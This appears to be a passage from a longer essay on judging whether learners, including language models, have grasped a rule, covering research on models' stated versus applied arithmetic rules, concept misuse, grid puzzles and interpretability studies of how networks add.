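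Adults can be wrong about their own methods too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the rightmost pair and only 12% the leftmost. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out a plausible reason for it. A pupil who knows the textbook rule might likewise give it as the reason for answers he reached another way.

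Choosing stockings isn't much like working through a sum, however. Siegler cites evidence that children as young as five can accurately report how they solved a problem if asked straight afterwards. He found an exception in his own results, but it usually lasted for only a few problems.

People can follow a rule of grammar all their lives without being able to state it. English speakers end "cats" with an s sound and "dogs" with a z sound, and they do the same with invented words. Few of them could explain that the choice depends on whether the vocal cords vibrate during the sound before it. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) gives the example of a fluent five-year-old who can't say what makes a sentence ungrammatical, and argues that use is what counts. This is a good reason not to require explanations from speakers, because if almost nobody who has a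 rule can state it, a tester learns almost nothing when someone fails to.

### Asking, testing and asking again

A tester can use a learner's explanation to choose test cases, then check the explanation against the results. She asks the learner for the rule, works out what it implies for new cases, tests the learner on some of them and then asks again. The most useful cases are those where different readings of the explanation give different answers.

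For example, a pupil correctly answers 58 − 23 and says that she takes the smaller number from the larger one. If she means the whole numbers, she will answer 14 for 62 − 48, but if she means the two digits in each column, she will answer 26. The teacher sets that problem, and the pupil writes 26. When the teacher asks again, the pupil explains that 2 from 8 is 6 and 4 from 6 is 2. The teacher can now test a more precise statement, which implies that the pupil will answer 14,222 for 15,300 − 9,522.

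A learner who states the right rule but gives a wrong answer may have slipped, or he may be reciting words he can't apply. A few more problems of the same kind will usually show which. If he gives right answers but states a wrong rule, the tester should choose cases where the stated rule and the intended one give different answers. If he still gives the intended answers, he can apply the rule better than he can state it.

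It also helps to include some random cases, which may reveal a gap that neither the learner nor the tester has noticed, and to test again on another day. In the group that practised only A + B − B problems, children who discovered the shortcut used it consistently for the rest of that session. A week later, fewer than 35% of them used it on any of the first four problems, though more than 90% were using it again by the end of the later session.

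Even if a learner's explanation always agrees with his answers, more than one rule will fit both, because he may understand his own words in an unusual way.

Even when the rule a pupil states agrees with his answers, it may not be what produces them. He might have learnt the rule as a sentence and the sums as a habit. This possibility is especially relevant to language models, which learn from texts full of correctly stated rules. To check, the teacher could change the rule and tell him to carry whenever a column reaches eight instead of ten, so that 5 + 4 becomes 11. If he still answers 9, he may be relying on habit, or he may just find the new rule confusing. If he answers 11, he can follow a stated rule for carrying, but he may still have done the ordinary sums from habit.

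## Language models: right answers, stated rules and applied rules

Language models often state a rule correctly and then fail to apply it, like a pupil who recites "carry the one" and then forgets to carry. This gives conflicting evidence about whether the model has grasped the rule. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving a model hundreds of problems and separately marking its answers, its statement of the rule and its use of the rule.

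Barman and colleagues tested language models on 214 pairs of school word problems. In one pair, the first problem is about Janet, who gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Her daily income is (a − b − c)d, where a, b, c and d stand for those four numbers. In the second problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, uses 89 and 53 of them for tests, and sells the rest for $17 each, so the right answer is (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485. The researchers asked each model for the formula behind the first problem, then gave that formula back to it with the values from the second. They also asked each model to answer the second problem directly.

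Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B are two open models from Alibaba, with about 32 billion and 8 billion adjustable numbers. They did almost equally well when they answered directly, scoring 91.6% and 90.2%, a difference of three problems. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%, a difference of 32 problems that the direct answers alone would not have revealed.

The larger model wrote 191 correct formulas and got the right answer from 181 of them. It also gave five right answers after writing an incorrect formula, so it may sometimes have ignored its formula and solved the new problem from scratch.

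The researchers then made the numbers much bigger, with the largest in each problem running to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B now got the right answer from only 90 of its 191 correct formulas. Most of the drop probably comes from doing arithmetic with very long numbers, not from difficulty extending a stated rule to unusual cases. When the researchers gave the model the same list of values and no formula, it did about equally badly, with 45.3% right against 43.5% with the formula.

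Some very small models were better at stating the rule than at getting the answer. On 190 easier addition and subtraction problems, SmolLM2-360M gave the right formula for 45.8% and the right number for only 20.0% after seeing five worked examples. Qwen3-8B, which is more than 20 times as large, gave the right number for 90.0% and the right formula for 64.7%. The marking may have understated Qwen's formula score because it accepted only formulas that matched the key exactly. A model that wrote b + a for a + b could lose the mark, as Benny did when he wrote 2/4 for 1/2.

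### Right sums with wrong steps

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave the models a rule for column addition and asked them to follow it. At each step, the model adds the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, puts the resulting digit at the front of the answer so far, and removes the last digit from each number. It has to write down its progress after every step and then give the sum.

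Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right. Barman and colleagues say in their main text that only 24 of those 90 had correct steps. Their appendix reports no runs with correct steps, even ignoring missing leading zeros and extra steps at the end. The two figures can't both be right, but either way, most of the right answers came with wrong steps.

For 55,900 + 40,560, the model removed the digits correctly but wrote 0 as the new digit of the answer every time. Its last step gave a total of 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

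Over all the lengths tested, Qwen3-32B gave 594 right sums, and only 28 of them matched the total in its own last step. Its carries were right about half the time, about as often as if it had always written the same carry. A teacher who took the written steps as an account of how the model added would therefore have been wrong. Yet writing the steps seems to have helped with long numbers. The model got 39% of 35-digit sums right this way, compared with 26% when it gave only the answer. Perhaps copying out the shrinking numbers, which it did almost perfectly, helped it keep the columns in line.

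The researchers found the same gap in 500 geometry questions, such as whether three points lie on a line. Each question included the rule for deciding, and half the correct answers were yes, so a model that guessed would get about 50% right. The researchers checked the working behind every right answer.

| Model | Right answers | Right answers with sound working |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.0% | 69.0% |
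| Qwen3-8B | 66.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% | 61.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2% | 8.6% |

OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored less than five points below Qwen3-32B for correct answers but 44 points below it for sound working.

### Letters for digits, and longer numbers

A learner that adds by a general rule should do equally well whichever number comes first and whatever symbols stand for the digits. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, using pairs of whole numbers with up to 20 digits. When they replaced the ten digits with arbitrary symbols, the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, fell from 99.8% to 7.5%. GPT-4o fell from 93.4% to 9.6%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 from 98.9% to 16.1%.

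Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match familiar patterns instead of following the rule of addition. The result shows that the models' skill depended heavily on familiar digits. But the new symbols also made the task longer, because a solver has to translate every symbol as well as add. A single error makes the answer wrong, so a learner who handled each of 20 columns correctly 95% of the time would get only 36% of the sums right.

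Explaining the rule to the models sometimes lowered their scores. When the prompt included the principles of addition and some examples, the share of sums in which Qwen2.5-7B carried correctly fell from 74% to between 38% and 55%, depending on the version. Asking a model to explain its method before adding did less harm, and raised one Llama model's score from 17% to 27%.

The clearest case of a learner failing on problems beyond a certain size comes from Barman and colleagues, who trained SmolLM-135M, a very small model, to add numbers with up to six digits. It then got 95% of new sums of that size right, 16% of sums of seven- or eight-digit numbers, and none with nine or ten digits. The longer numbers are *out-of-distribution cases* for this model, meaning they are unlike the cases in its training. Slips can't explain the result, since a learner who slips on 5% of sums with up to six digits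 should still get most nine-digit sums right. A tester who used only numbers with up to six digits would have concluded that the model could add fairly well.

How far a model extends a rule also depends on how the numbers are presented. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on sums with up to 20 digits, failed every sum with 23 or 24 digits. With extra labels in training that marked each digit's column, it got 34% of those sums right. The labels contain no information about carrying, so part of the original difficulty must have been in lining up the digits.

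### Concepts that models define and misapply

A person who defines a concept well probably understands it, because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write bad haikus. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses the word *keystone* for a small set of questions that nobody who misunderstood the concept in a human way could answer entirely correctly. Correct answers to a keystone prove that a learner understands the concept if the learner could misunderstand it only in the ways people do, but they may prove nothing about a model that goes wrong in other ways.

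"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. About 94% of the definitions were correct. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they were wrong about 27% of the time in deciding whether something was an example, and 40% of the time in producing or editing one. (The paper reports the 27% as 0.55, on a scale where pure guessing scores 1.) In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

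Because a definition alone may be too easy a test, Mancoridis and colleagues tried crediting a model with a concept only if it defined the concept and classified several examples correctly. Models that passed this stricter test were only modestly more likely to get ten further questions right.

Language models define concepts correctly so readily that a correct definition is weak evidence that they can use the concept. It is less clear whether they are worse than people at using concepts they can define. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people make them. Some of the questions would be hard for anyone, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias.

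The researchers also asked models to judge their own examples. GPT-4o's judgement conflicted with what it had set out to produce about 32% of the time, compared with under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. But when o3-mini marked answers to questions it had made up, about a third of its marks were wrong.

### Right grids from unintended rules

A model can also solve a puzzle with a rule that the puzzle's designers didn't intend. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked each model to state a rule as well as give the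 transformed grid.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row. The models received colours as numbers, and Claude's rule was to take the least frequent numbers, sort them, and return the second smallest. Claude's rule fits all the examples and gave the right answer. Both rules would give 5 for the row 3, 5, 8, but for 5, 3, 8 the intended rule would give 3 and Claude's would give 5.

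o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles when given the grids as text, and people solved 73%. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people saw the grids as pictures and so had no numbers to sort. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids.

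When the models also received pictures, they stated the intended rule more often than they applied it correctly. Gemini stated the rule for 23.5% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 5.8%, and o3 stated the rule for 40.0% and produced the right grid for 29.2%. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, which suggests they had more trouble reading the picture than working out the rule. Counting right grids thus overstated the models' grasp of the rules when they worked from text and understated it when they worked from pictures.

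The stated rules seem to be a reasonable guide to what the models did, since the grid followed from the rule in more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. But a model didn't always use the same rule for the same puzzle, much like the pupils who shifted between subtraction faults. When the researchers gave each model 48 of the puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of them. So for some puzzles, a tester can describe only the rule a model used on a particular attempt.

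### Stating a rule learned only from examples

A few experiments have found models that could state a rule after learning only from examples of it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained OpenAI models on the distances between known cities and a city that appeared only under a code name. When asked afterwards, a model could identify the city as Paris. Models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write its definition and work backwards from an output to the input. The examples weren't in the prompt when the researchers asked, so the models couldn't have found the rule by rereading them. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated rules.

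In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) found something similar with habits. They trained models to prefer risky choices, using examples that never described the choices as risky, and the models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment by Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in which models learned newly invented words and could explain their meanings in their own words.

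These early results count against the idea that a model's statement of a rule is always copied from its training texts, since no text could have stated which city the code name stood for. The results don't show that the model uses the statement when it answers. A learner may learn to answer correctly first and be able to describe its answers only when someone asks, as the children who discovered Siegler and Stern's shortcut did.

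### Slips, shortcuts and missing rules

Some of these failures may be slips by models that have the rule but not enough room to write out their working. Barman and colleagues switched off Qwen's extended reasoning, and one of their experiments shows how much difference written working can make. They gave Llama-3.1-8B numbered procedures of up to five operations, such as doubling a number and then subtracting another. It did 99.6% of the separate calculations correctly. On whole procedures, it was right 27.5% of the time when it had to give only the final answer and 97.2% of the time when it could write down the result of each operation.

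Training a model to reason at length can have a similar effect. When Yan and colleagues replaced digits with symbols, Llama-3.3-70B added the columns correctly in under 1% of sums. A version trained on long reasoning did so in 43%, as marked by a language model that checked the working. Someone who had tested only the first version could reasonably have concluded that the model couldn't add in unfamiliar symbols.

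People also make more mistakes on longer sums. A person who slipped on one column in a hundred would get only about 70% of 35-digit sums right. The same calculation gives a rough check on the models. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right with the supplied rule. If slips are independent and equally likely in every column, it should get about 48% (0.9⁷) of 35-digit sums right. It got 39%, so slips could explain most of the decline. Llama-3.1-70B got 82% of five-digit sums right, so under the same assumptions it should get about 25% of 35-digit sums right. It got none, which slips at a steady rate can't explain.

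Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, looked for patterns in the mistakes of stronger models. They gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, and asked for just the answer. All the models got worse as the numbers got longer. In most of their mistakes, the model either shifted one number a few places to the left or right before adding, or made a carrying mistake in a column that added up to exactly 9 or 10. These two types accounted for 92% of Gemini's mistakes, 88% of Claude's and 63% of GPT-5's.

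GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was divisible by three. It receives long numbers in blocks of three digits, and a shorter block at the end seems to make misalignment more likely. Yan and colleagues had treated uneven accuracy at different lengths as a sign that a model has no general rule. GPT-5's results show that some unevenness may come from how a model receives numbers.

The carrying mistakes look much like slips. Bie and colleagues assumed that a model had the same chance of error at each of these columns, and for several models this predicted fairly well how many it would get through before its first error. If that chance is one in 20, a model will get a sum with 15 such columns right about 46% of the time.

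But the same mistakes fit a rival rule. Language models write an answer from left to right, so they have to predict whether a column receives a carry before they have worked out the columns to its right. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), models do this using only the next column to the right. In 147 + 291, the tens add up to 13, so the hundreds must receive a carry, and the shortcut correctly gives 4 as the first digit. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units. The shortcut ignores the units, so the model has to guess between 3 and 4. If the digits are random, only one column in ten adds up to 9, so the shortcut works for most short sums. It works less well for sums of several numbers, because larger carries are possible and more column totals leave the carry uncertain.

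A tester can partly separate random slips from a fixed shortcut by repeating the same questions, because a shortcut should produce errors on the same ones each time. Yan and colleagues gave models each sum ten times in both orders. Out of 50,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B got one order right and the other wrong at least five times out of ten for 3,232 pairs, but all ten times for only six. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 5,086 and 1,771. The smaller model's inconsistency therefore looks mostly random, but about a third of the larger model's appeared in all ten trials. A rule for addition should give the same answer to A + B and B + A, so some part of how the larger model handled those pairs must have depended on the order.

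Other researchers argue that models do form and apply abstract rules, but this is hard to establish because the training data may have included similar cases. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) acknowledges that memorised patterns could explain why models' judgements of rule violations are similar to people's but vary less.

Zimmerman and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with invented languages. They described each language's rules in ordinary English, without examples, and chose rules for which the usual patterns of real text would often lead to a wrong answer. They tested GPT-4o, Llama, OLMo and Qwen, with Qwen's extended reasoning on and off, and collected 50 outputs from each for every rule. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly.

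This is good evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat common sequences of words. It doesn't conflict with the failures in arithmetic, because models can sometimes apply a rule they have never seen without doing so reliably. Zimmerman and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and don't claim that models understand as people do.

Most of the models in these experiments were small, or had newer successors by the end of 2026. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all date from 2025, and later systems have proved major theorems. A failure in a small open model with its reasoning switched off is therefore poor evidence about the strongest systems, though proving theorems doesn't show that they can do long addition. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could write and run a short program, getting nearly all the sums right. Its remaining errors came from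 not using the program or miscopying its result. A tester has to decide whether the learner is the model alone or the model with its tools.

### Errors in the answer key

So far the marker has known the right answer, which is easy to arrange for sums. On harder problems, the answer key can be wrong, and a learner may then lose marks for a right answer.

Errors in an answer key matter more as learners improve. Suppose a key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, and a learner's wrong answers never match it. A learner who makes 200 mistakes will also lose marks for about 16 right answers, which is about 7% of the lost marks. A learner who makes only ten mistakes will lose marks for about 20 right answers, which is two-thirds of the lost marks. Checking every answer marked wrong will restore these marks, but it won't find the cases where the learner made the same mistake as the key.

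How a marker reads an answer can also matter. Bie and colleagues accepted a response if any number in it was the correct sum, so for a sum of 1,234 they would have accepted "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999." This would be a poor way to mark an exam, but it is reasonable for a study of why models fail, because it avoids counting untidy answers as failures in arithmetic.

For puzzles that ask the solver to find a rule, the answer key also depends on which rule the designers intended. In one of the grid puzzles that Beger and colleagues used, the solver was meant to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. Beger and colleagues accepted that this rule fitted every example in the puzzle, but Gemini's grid was marked wrong because it didn't match the one produced by the designers' rule.

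## Inspecting the mechanism

A tester can examine how a learner is built, as well as the learner's answers and explanations. In section 149 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein discusses the idea that knowing the alphabet is a state of the mind. He writes that someone who says this is thinking of a state of some apparatus, perhaps the brain, that explains why a person can recite the letters. But then there ought to be two criteria for the state, one of them the construction of the apparatus "quite apart from what it does". If the reciting is our only evidence for the state, we can't use the state to explain the reciting.

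In section 156, Wittgenstein compares a practised reader with a beginner who only pretends to read. The same thing may go through both their minds as they say a word, so we want to say that two different mechanisms must be at work in their brains. Wittgenstein answers that these mechanisms are only hypotheses, models that sum up what we observe. An objector in section 158 thinks that we just know too little about the brain, and that if we knew more, we could look inside a pupil's head and see that training had set up the reading connection. Wittgenstein asks the objector what he knows about these things. If the objector is certain before anyone has looked, he has only found a form of account that convinces him.

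That was a fair reply to a teacher in the 1940s, but it has less force against someone who studies a neural network. A network's behaviour depends on numbers called *weights*, which are set during training. Researchers can read every weight, record every intermediate result, and change any of these values to observe the effect. They therefore have the criterion that section 149 requires, although a list of weights isn't yet a description of a method. Knowing how a machine is built can also supply an assumption that no set of answers can. For example, an engineer who sees that an adding machine has only two states has the bound that makes nineteen sums conclusive.

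### Adding by turning

The most detailed studies concern *modular addition*, in which totals start again after a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers from 0 to 112, with totals starting again from 0 at 113. There are 12,769 such sums, and the network saw 30% of them in training. It first memorised those and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the others right.

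Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by turning. An ordinary clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with two formulas from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 300° and 90°, the first gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, so the answer is 1.

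The network picks out that answer by scoring every candidate by the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the total. The right answer gets a score of 1, but its neighbours, 12 and 2, get 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer would lead by only about 0.0015. The network widens this lead by using several circles with different step sizes and adding up the scores. The table adds a second circle to the clock, with steps of 150°.

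| Steps from the right answer | Score, 30° circle | Score, 150° circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five circles. The network did much worse when they removed any one of the five from its output, and slightly better when they removed everything except the five.

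They could also follow the method as it developed, like the imagined observer in section 158 who watches the reading connection form. It grew gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network was still doing badly on new sums. The method was largely in place before the network's answers improved, which happened only as training removed what it had memorised. Because the growth was gradual, looking inside doesn't identify a first sum that the network really added, just as listening to the trainee didn't identify the first word he read.

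### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks that give the same answers may use different methods. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the turning method the Clock and reports that some networks used another method, the Pizza. In the Pizza method, a network takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3 on an ordinary clock, this point lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°, and doubling the angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. For 6 and 7, the point lies in the direction of 195°, and doubling gives 390°, which is the same direction as 30°.

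The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the totals are 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers, so no two were exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still caused errors. When they restricted one network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another.

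Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues revised this account in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They downloaded trained networks from the 2023 study and examined whole groups of neurons, the small units that make up a network, instead of single ones. They found the same disc-shaped pattern in both the Clock and the Pizza, where the two should have differed. They concluded that the networks use one method, and that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

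McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe a more general method that covers all these networks. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. The idea comes from the Chinese remainder theorem. For instance, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. In the networks, the sets have blurred edges. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, add that single neurons give noisy signals, and that the noise largely cancels out when the signals are combined in something like a majority vote.

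*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circles a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but researchers have changed their minds about how a network combines two points on a circle. The earlier experiments showed convincingly which circles a network needed, but their results fitted more than one account of how it combined the points. Evidence about a mechanism can therefore fit more than one description, just as test cases can fit more than one rule.

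A tester could have found out whether the network was right by running all 12,769 sums. By inspecting it, she learns how it gets its answers. Even a perfect account of this network wouldn't show that it can add larger numbers, because it cannot take the number 113 as an input.

### Sums inside language models

Language models can receive numbers of any length, but their methods are harder to describe. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including two of Meta's Llama models. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, then replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If this changed the answer's probability a lot, the part mattered.

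Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose another neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 165. Only 158 has its score raised by all three. The researchers call this method a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%.

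On average, more of these neurons covered the problems that one model got wrong than the ones it got right, but their total support for the right answer was slightly lower. The researchers had expected the models' mistakes to come from problems that too few of these neurons covered. A large enough collection of patterns could still produce the right answer to every sum within a limited range, but the finding is a reason to doubt that models that succeed on numbers up to 1,000 would also succeed on longer ones.

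Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, one path through the network estimates the size of the total while another computes the last digit. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

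The model's explanation described addition correctly but misdescribed what the model had done. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from texts that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing them. A teacher who heard the explanation would have credited the model with a method that works for numbers of any length. The model may still be able to use that method when it writes out each step, which this example didn't test.

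In other cases, an explanation did match. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found an internal step for the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. When its written reasoning described calculating the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of any calculation. This result is weaker evidence than the first, since Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. As *Circuit Tracing* explains, researchers also trace the steps in a "replacement model", in which they have substituted more readable parts trained to approximate the originals. Some of the steps they see may therefore occur only in the replacement.

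### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It also represents the months in a circle, but it doesn't use the circle for the addition. A researcher who had stopped after finding the circle would naturally have guessed, wrongly, that the model moves six steps around it.

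The evidence comes from moving the model's internal activity from one question to another. When Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant activity from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. When they moved activity from 6 + 8 into a question about months, it tended to answer February.

Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. They form groups with patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. For 18 + 4, one group indicates that the total is even, another that it is 2 more than a multiple of 5, and another that it ends in 2. This looks more orderly than a bag of heuristics, although the two studies examined closely related models. The difference may come partly from how researchers sort the neurons. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge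 using categories that people find easy to recognise.

All six of these intervals divide 100, so the groups can't distinguish 14 from 114. That probably explains why the model sometimes answered 114 when the researchers moved activity from the question about August. It also gives a tester a reason to try totals above 100, which she might not have thought to do from the answers alone.

Inspection can also show where a mistake occurs. The model often gave the wrong month for questions such as twenty months after October. When the researchers moved the model's activity from questions it had got wrong into ordinary sums, the model gave the correct total, such as 30, in 63% of cases. So it had often added correctly and then failed to turn the total into the right month. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the model makes that conversion, and they don't assume that other models work the same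 way.

### Parts that stay idle

Researchers in these studies mostly observe a model working on a narrow set of problems they have chosen. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) follows earlier work in using only sums whose numbers and answer each reach the model as a single unit of text. For Llama models, such numbers run up to about 1,000. Only about 500,000 additions of two numbers have totals up to 1,000, so a tester could try them all. These studies leave out longer sums, which are too numerous to test in full.

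A mechanism that works on small numbers may be incomplete or unused on larger ones. When Feucht and colleagues disabled all the neurons in the layer except their 28, most of the new mistakes came from sums in which both numbers were large, so the 28 probably left out some of the neurons needed for such sums. Barman and colleagues report that training can improve a model's internal representation of numbers without giving it a procedure that extends to longer numbers.

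Researchers could also miss an exception entirely. Suppose a network follows quus, and a few of its neurons become active only when one of the numbers is 57 or more. If researchers study only sums of smaller numbers, those neurons stay idle and switching them off changes nothing, so the researchers would leave them out of their description. A description based on chosen inputs can therefore miss exceptions outside those inputs, just as a test battery can, unless someone also examines the weights to work out what the idle neurons would do.

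### Guarantees from the weights

Researchers can try to use a network's weights to prove a claim about every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for 151 small networks trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

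The networks give more weight to larger numbers and copy the number with the most weight. Because they combine the numbers in something like a weighted average, checking a few simple sequences can show what they will do on many complicated ones. Suppose a network picks 40 from every sequence that ends in 25 and contains only 40, 25 and 12, or only 40, 25 and 7. It must then also pick 40 from the sequence 12, 7, 40, 25. A proof based on this takes far fewer calculations than running the network on every sequence. Gross and colleagues also tried shorter proofs that rely on more of their account of the mechanism.

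| Type of proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of how the network weighs numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees get weaker because the account leaves out small irregularities in the weights. To be certain, the researchers have to assume that these irregularities combine in the most harmful way. When they simplified several parts of the network separately, the assumed effect was so much worse than the actual effect that the guarantee became useless.

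A random test would take less work. A network with 99.92% accuracy has about a 79% chance of passing the 299 random questions needed to rule out an error rate of 1%. But passing would not show where the network's mistakes are. The second proof in the table certifies particular sequences, so any mistakes must be among the remaining 4.7%, or about 790,000 sequences. The network could still have learned a rival rule that differs from the intended one only on those sequences.

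Proofs of this kind become more useful as the number of inputs grows. With ten numbers instead of four, there are more than 10^18 sequences, far too many to run. By the researchers' formula, the computation needed to check the simpler sequences grows only with the square of the number of inputs, so ten numbers would take about six times as much as four.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to judge explanations too, and cites later work that uses it. A program takes the weights and a proposed explanation and calculates an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. If researchers have misread the mechanism, the guarantee will be weak but still true. This is an advantage over a description like the Clock, which can look convincing for years and still be wrong.

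The main obstacle is size. The networks that Gross and colleagues studied have a single layer and about 8,300 weights each, while Llama-3.1-8B has about a million times as many weights. The researchers' proofs also cover only sequences of a fixed length, so they don't cover a rule that applies to infinitely many cases.

### A proof about a program

A proof can cover infinitely many cases if the learner writes its rule as a program. For example, a language model could write a program for column addition and a proof that the program always gives the sum. A *proof checker*, another program, accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones.

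The proof could work one column at a time. After the program has processed the last k columns, the number it has written, plus the carry times 10^k, should equal the sum of the numbers formed by the last k digits of each input. This is true before it starts, when everything is zero. If it is true after k columns, it is also true after the next, as long as the program handles that column correctly. The checker can confirm that it does by trying all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. For 68 + 57, the program writes 5 and carries 1 after the first column, and 5 + 1 × 10 is 15, the sum of 8 and 7. After the second, it has written 25 and carries 1, and 25 + 1 × 100 is 125.

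This argument covers numbers of any length. It needs no assumption about how many states the program has, since every step is in the program's text. Kripke's worry about what a machine ought to compute doesn't arise either, because the tester states what she wants from the program. But she has to read that statement carefully, because a checker would equally accept a proof that a program for quus always gives the quus answer.

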